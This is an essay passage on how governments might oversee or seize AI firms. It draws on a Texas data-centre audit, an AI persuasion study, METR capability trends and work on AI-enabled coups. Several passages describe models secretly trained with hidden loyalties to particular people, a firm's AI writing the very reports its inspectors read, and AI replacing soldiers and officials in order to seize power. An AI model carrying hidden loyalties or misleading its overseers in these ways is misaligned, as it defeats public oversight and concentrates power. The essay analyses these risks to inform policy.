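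Superhuman AI might also make a seized firm easier to run, because a model could replace any researchers who left, as long as it obeyed its new owner. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that someone could secretly train a model to serve a particular person while it appeared to serve everyone. If a firm's executives had done this, a government that seized the weights would be using a model that secretly served those executives.

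### What officials can see

The Texas audit shows that a government can get information from companies that want something from it. ERCOT sent data centre developers more than 250 questions on subjects such as water use, tax breaks and effects on nearby communities. Texas had struggled to collect figures on water before, but by early December developers had responded for 95 per cent of the projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

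The public will see much less. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but the developers of only six had agreed by 3 December. ERCOT then offered to publish each site's county instead of its exact location. It will not name projects whose developers refuse.

Electricity and water are also much easier to measure than an AI model's capabilities. Officials mostly learn about a model from the developer's reports and from tests, and a company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. This may be tolerable in late 2026, because customers, competitors and academics also test released models and often find what a company has missed or left out.

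A firm with superhuman AI could have its model write the reports that inspectors read. Inspectors would then have to find mistakes and omissions in reports written with more expertise than they had. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for governments that use AI in their own administration, where the AI's decisions may become too complex for people to review without help from still more AI. If inspectors needed AI to check a firm's reports, they would need a model that the firm had not made.

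Officials could still monitor the physical inputs. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so the state could detect one even without knowing what the model could do. This monitoring works best before a firm gets far ahead, since a firm that already had superhuman AI might improve it with much less new hardware.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better than skilled humans at changing people's minds, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

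The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among participants who initially opposed the policy being argued for, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

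The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

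In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

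These results don't show that an AI company could persuade a country not to regulate it. The participants were paid, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. In an election, most people would ignore a stranger who wanted to argue by text for that long. But people talk to their AI assistants voluntarily, often every week, and the experiments did not test the effect of the same AI raising a subject repeatedly.

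Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers would gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In late 2026, competition limits this power, since someone who distrusts one company's assistant can ask another's. If one firm had a lasting lead, no other assistant could argue equally well against that firm's assistant.

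Polls suggest that a coalition against the AI companies could form now. Dalrymple cites a Gallup poll in which nearly four in ten Americans said AI did more harm than good and nearly eight in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. More than seven in ten voters did not want a data centre near their homes. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion. In Texas, Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The election involved many issues, so it can't show how much this promise mattered, but the promise did not prevent her from winning.

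This coalition is mostly concerned with buildings, electricity bills and jobs. A family that objects to a noisy data centre next door may have no view on who should control the model inside it, and might be satisfied if the company built somewhere else. The coalition also faces well-funded opponents. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* cites a count of more than $180 million spent on the 2026 elections by political groups backed by cryptocurrency, AI and pro-Israel donors, but does not give the AI companies' share.

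A firm could block a new law without winning over the public. In the United States, a law needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and usually the president, so the firm would only have to persuade enough people in one chamber or the White House. Persuasive AI would be more useful for this than for changing the opinions of millions of voters, because a few hundred politicians and their advisers already read long arguments as part of their jobs.

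### Nine doublings, or twenty-seven

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months. METR's figures for 2019 to 2025 as a whole give a doubling time of about seven months. The table shows how many times the length would double at each rate during three of the antitrust cases.

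| Case | Start and end | Months | Full doublings, one every four months | Full doublings, one every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Complaint, May 1998, to appeal ruling, June 2001 | 37 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | Complaint, December 2020, to trial judgment, November 2025 | 59 | 14 | 8 |
| Bell System | Complaint, November 1974, to breakup, January 1984 | 110 | 27 | 15 |

Suppose that when the government sues, a company's best model can do a job that takes a person 16 hours. If that length doubled every four months, it would double nine times during a case as long as Microsoft's. By the end, the company would have a model that could do a job of about 8,200 hours, or four years of one person's work.

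The same calculation for the Bell case shows why this is an illustration and not a forecast. Twenty-seven doublings would turn the 16-hour task into one of more than two billion hours, about a million years of one person's work. Nobody could set or mark such a test, so the trend must become meaningless well before then. METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Progress could also slow if chips, electricity or money ran short, or speed up if AI did more of the research. And task length measures what a model can do, not a company's power over a government. The company's rivals and any AI the government used would be improving at the same time.

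The calculation also assumes that the government sues and then waits, but a judge could order the company to stop training new models until the case was over. Other tools work much faster than an antitrust suit. ERCOT paused grid approvals on the day Abbott gave his order, and in 1917 Wilson took over the railroads under a law Congress had already passed. The 60 to 90 day waiting period in Amodei's proposal is shorter than one doubling time at either rate.

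A government willing to use these faster instruments therefore still has time to act in late 2026, when no company has a decisive lead. But it might not be able to wait for proof that a company is dangerous, because the first use of superhuman AI against the state could leave it unable to respond.

### If the state wins

A government that took over such a firm would have the same AI, and one person might control it. Dalrymple notes that governments do not always intervene to restrain a company. In 1773 Parliament intervened to limit the East India Company's violence, but in its dispute with Anthropic the Trump administration intervened to remove limits the company had set on its own technology.

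Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay most of the taxes, do the state's work and serve in its army. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI as its officials, police and soldiers might hardly need its citizens. Elections could continue, but a leader who ignored the result would have much less to fear from a strike, a mutiny or a refusal to pay taxes.

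*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt the process, so the outcome is not inevitable. The objection matters less if a government seizes superhuman AI from one leading firm, because the government would not have to wait decades for the AI to replace officials and soldiers.

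Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed the help of many people, some of whom could refuse or reveal the plan. Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that was loyal only to him. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI that the government or army then adopted. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. They consider heads of state as well as company executives, so transferring control of the AI from a company to a president would not remove the danger.

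Even Putin needed enough prosecutors, judges, bailiffs and engineers to cooperate when he took Yukos, and they did. The need for people's cooperation has often stopped governments from taking over companies, as when British staff left Iran's refinery, but it has also protected the public from governments. Superhuman AI would weaken both effects.

Davidson and his co-authors suggest building rules into AI models against helping anyone seize power illegally, having independent checks for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access instead of one. The measures are sensible, but each has a weakness. A president who controlled the agency in charge could order it to retrain the model. If Congress, the courts and the states all had access to a powerful model, thieves would have more places to steal it from.

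The British Parliament dealt with a smaller version of the problem by limiting how many Indian posts ministers could fill. Congress could similarly limit what a president may do with a seized AI model and specify who must approve its use. It would have to put these rules in the law that authorized the seizure, because a president who already controlled the model would have little reason to accept them.
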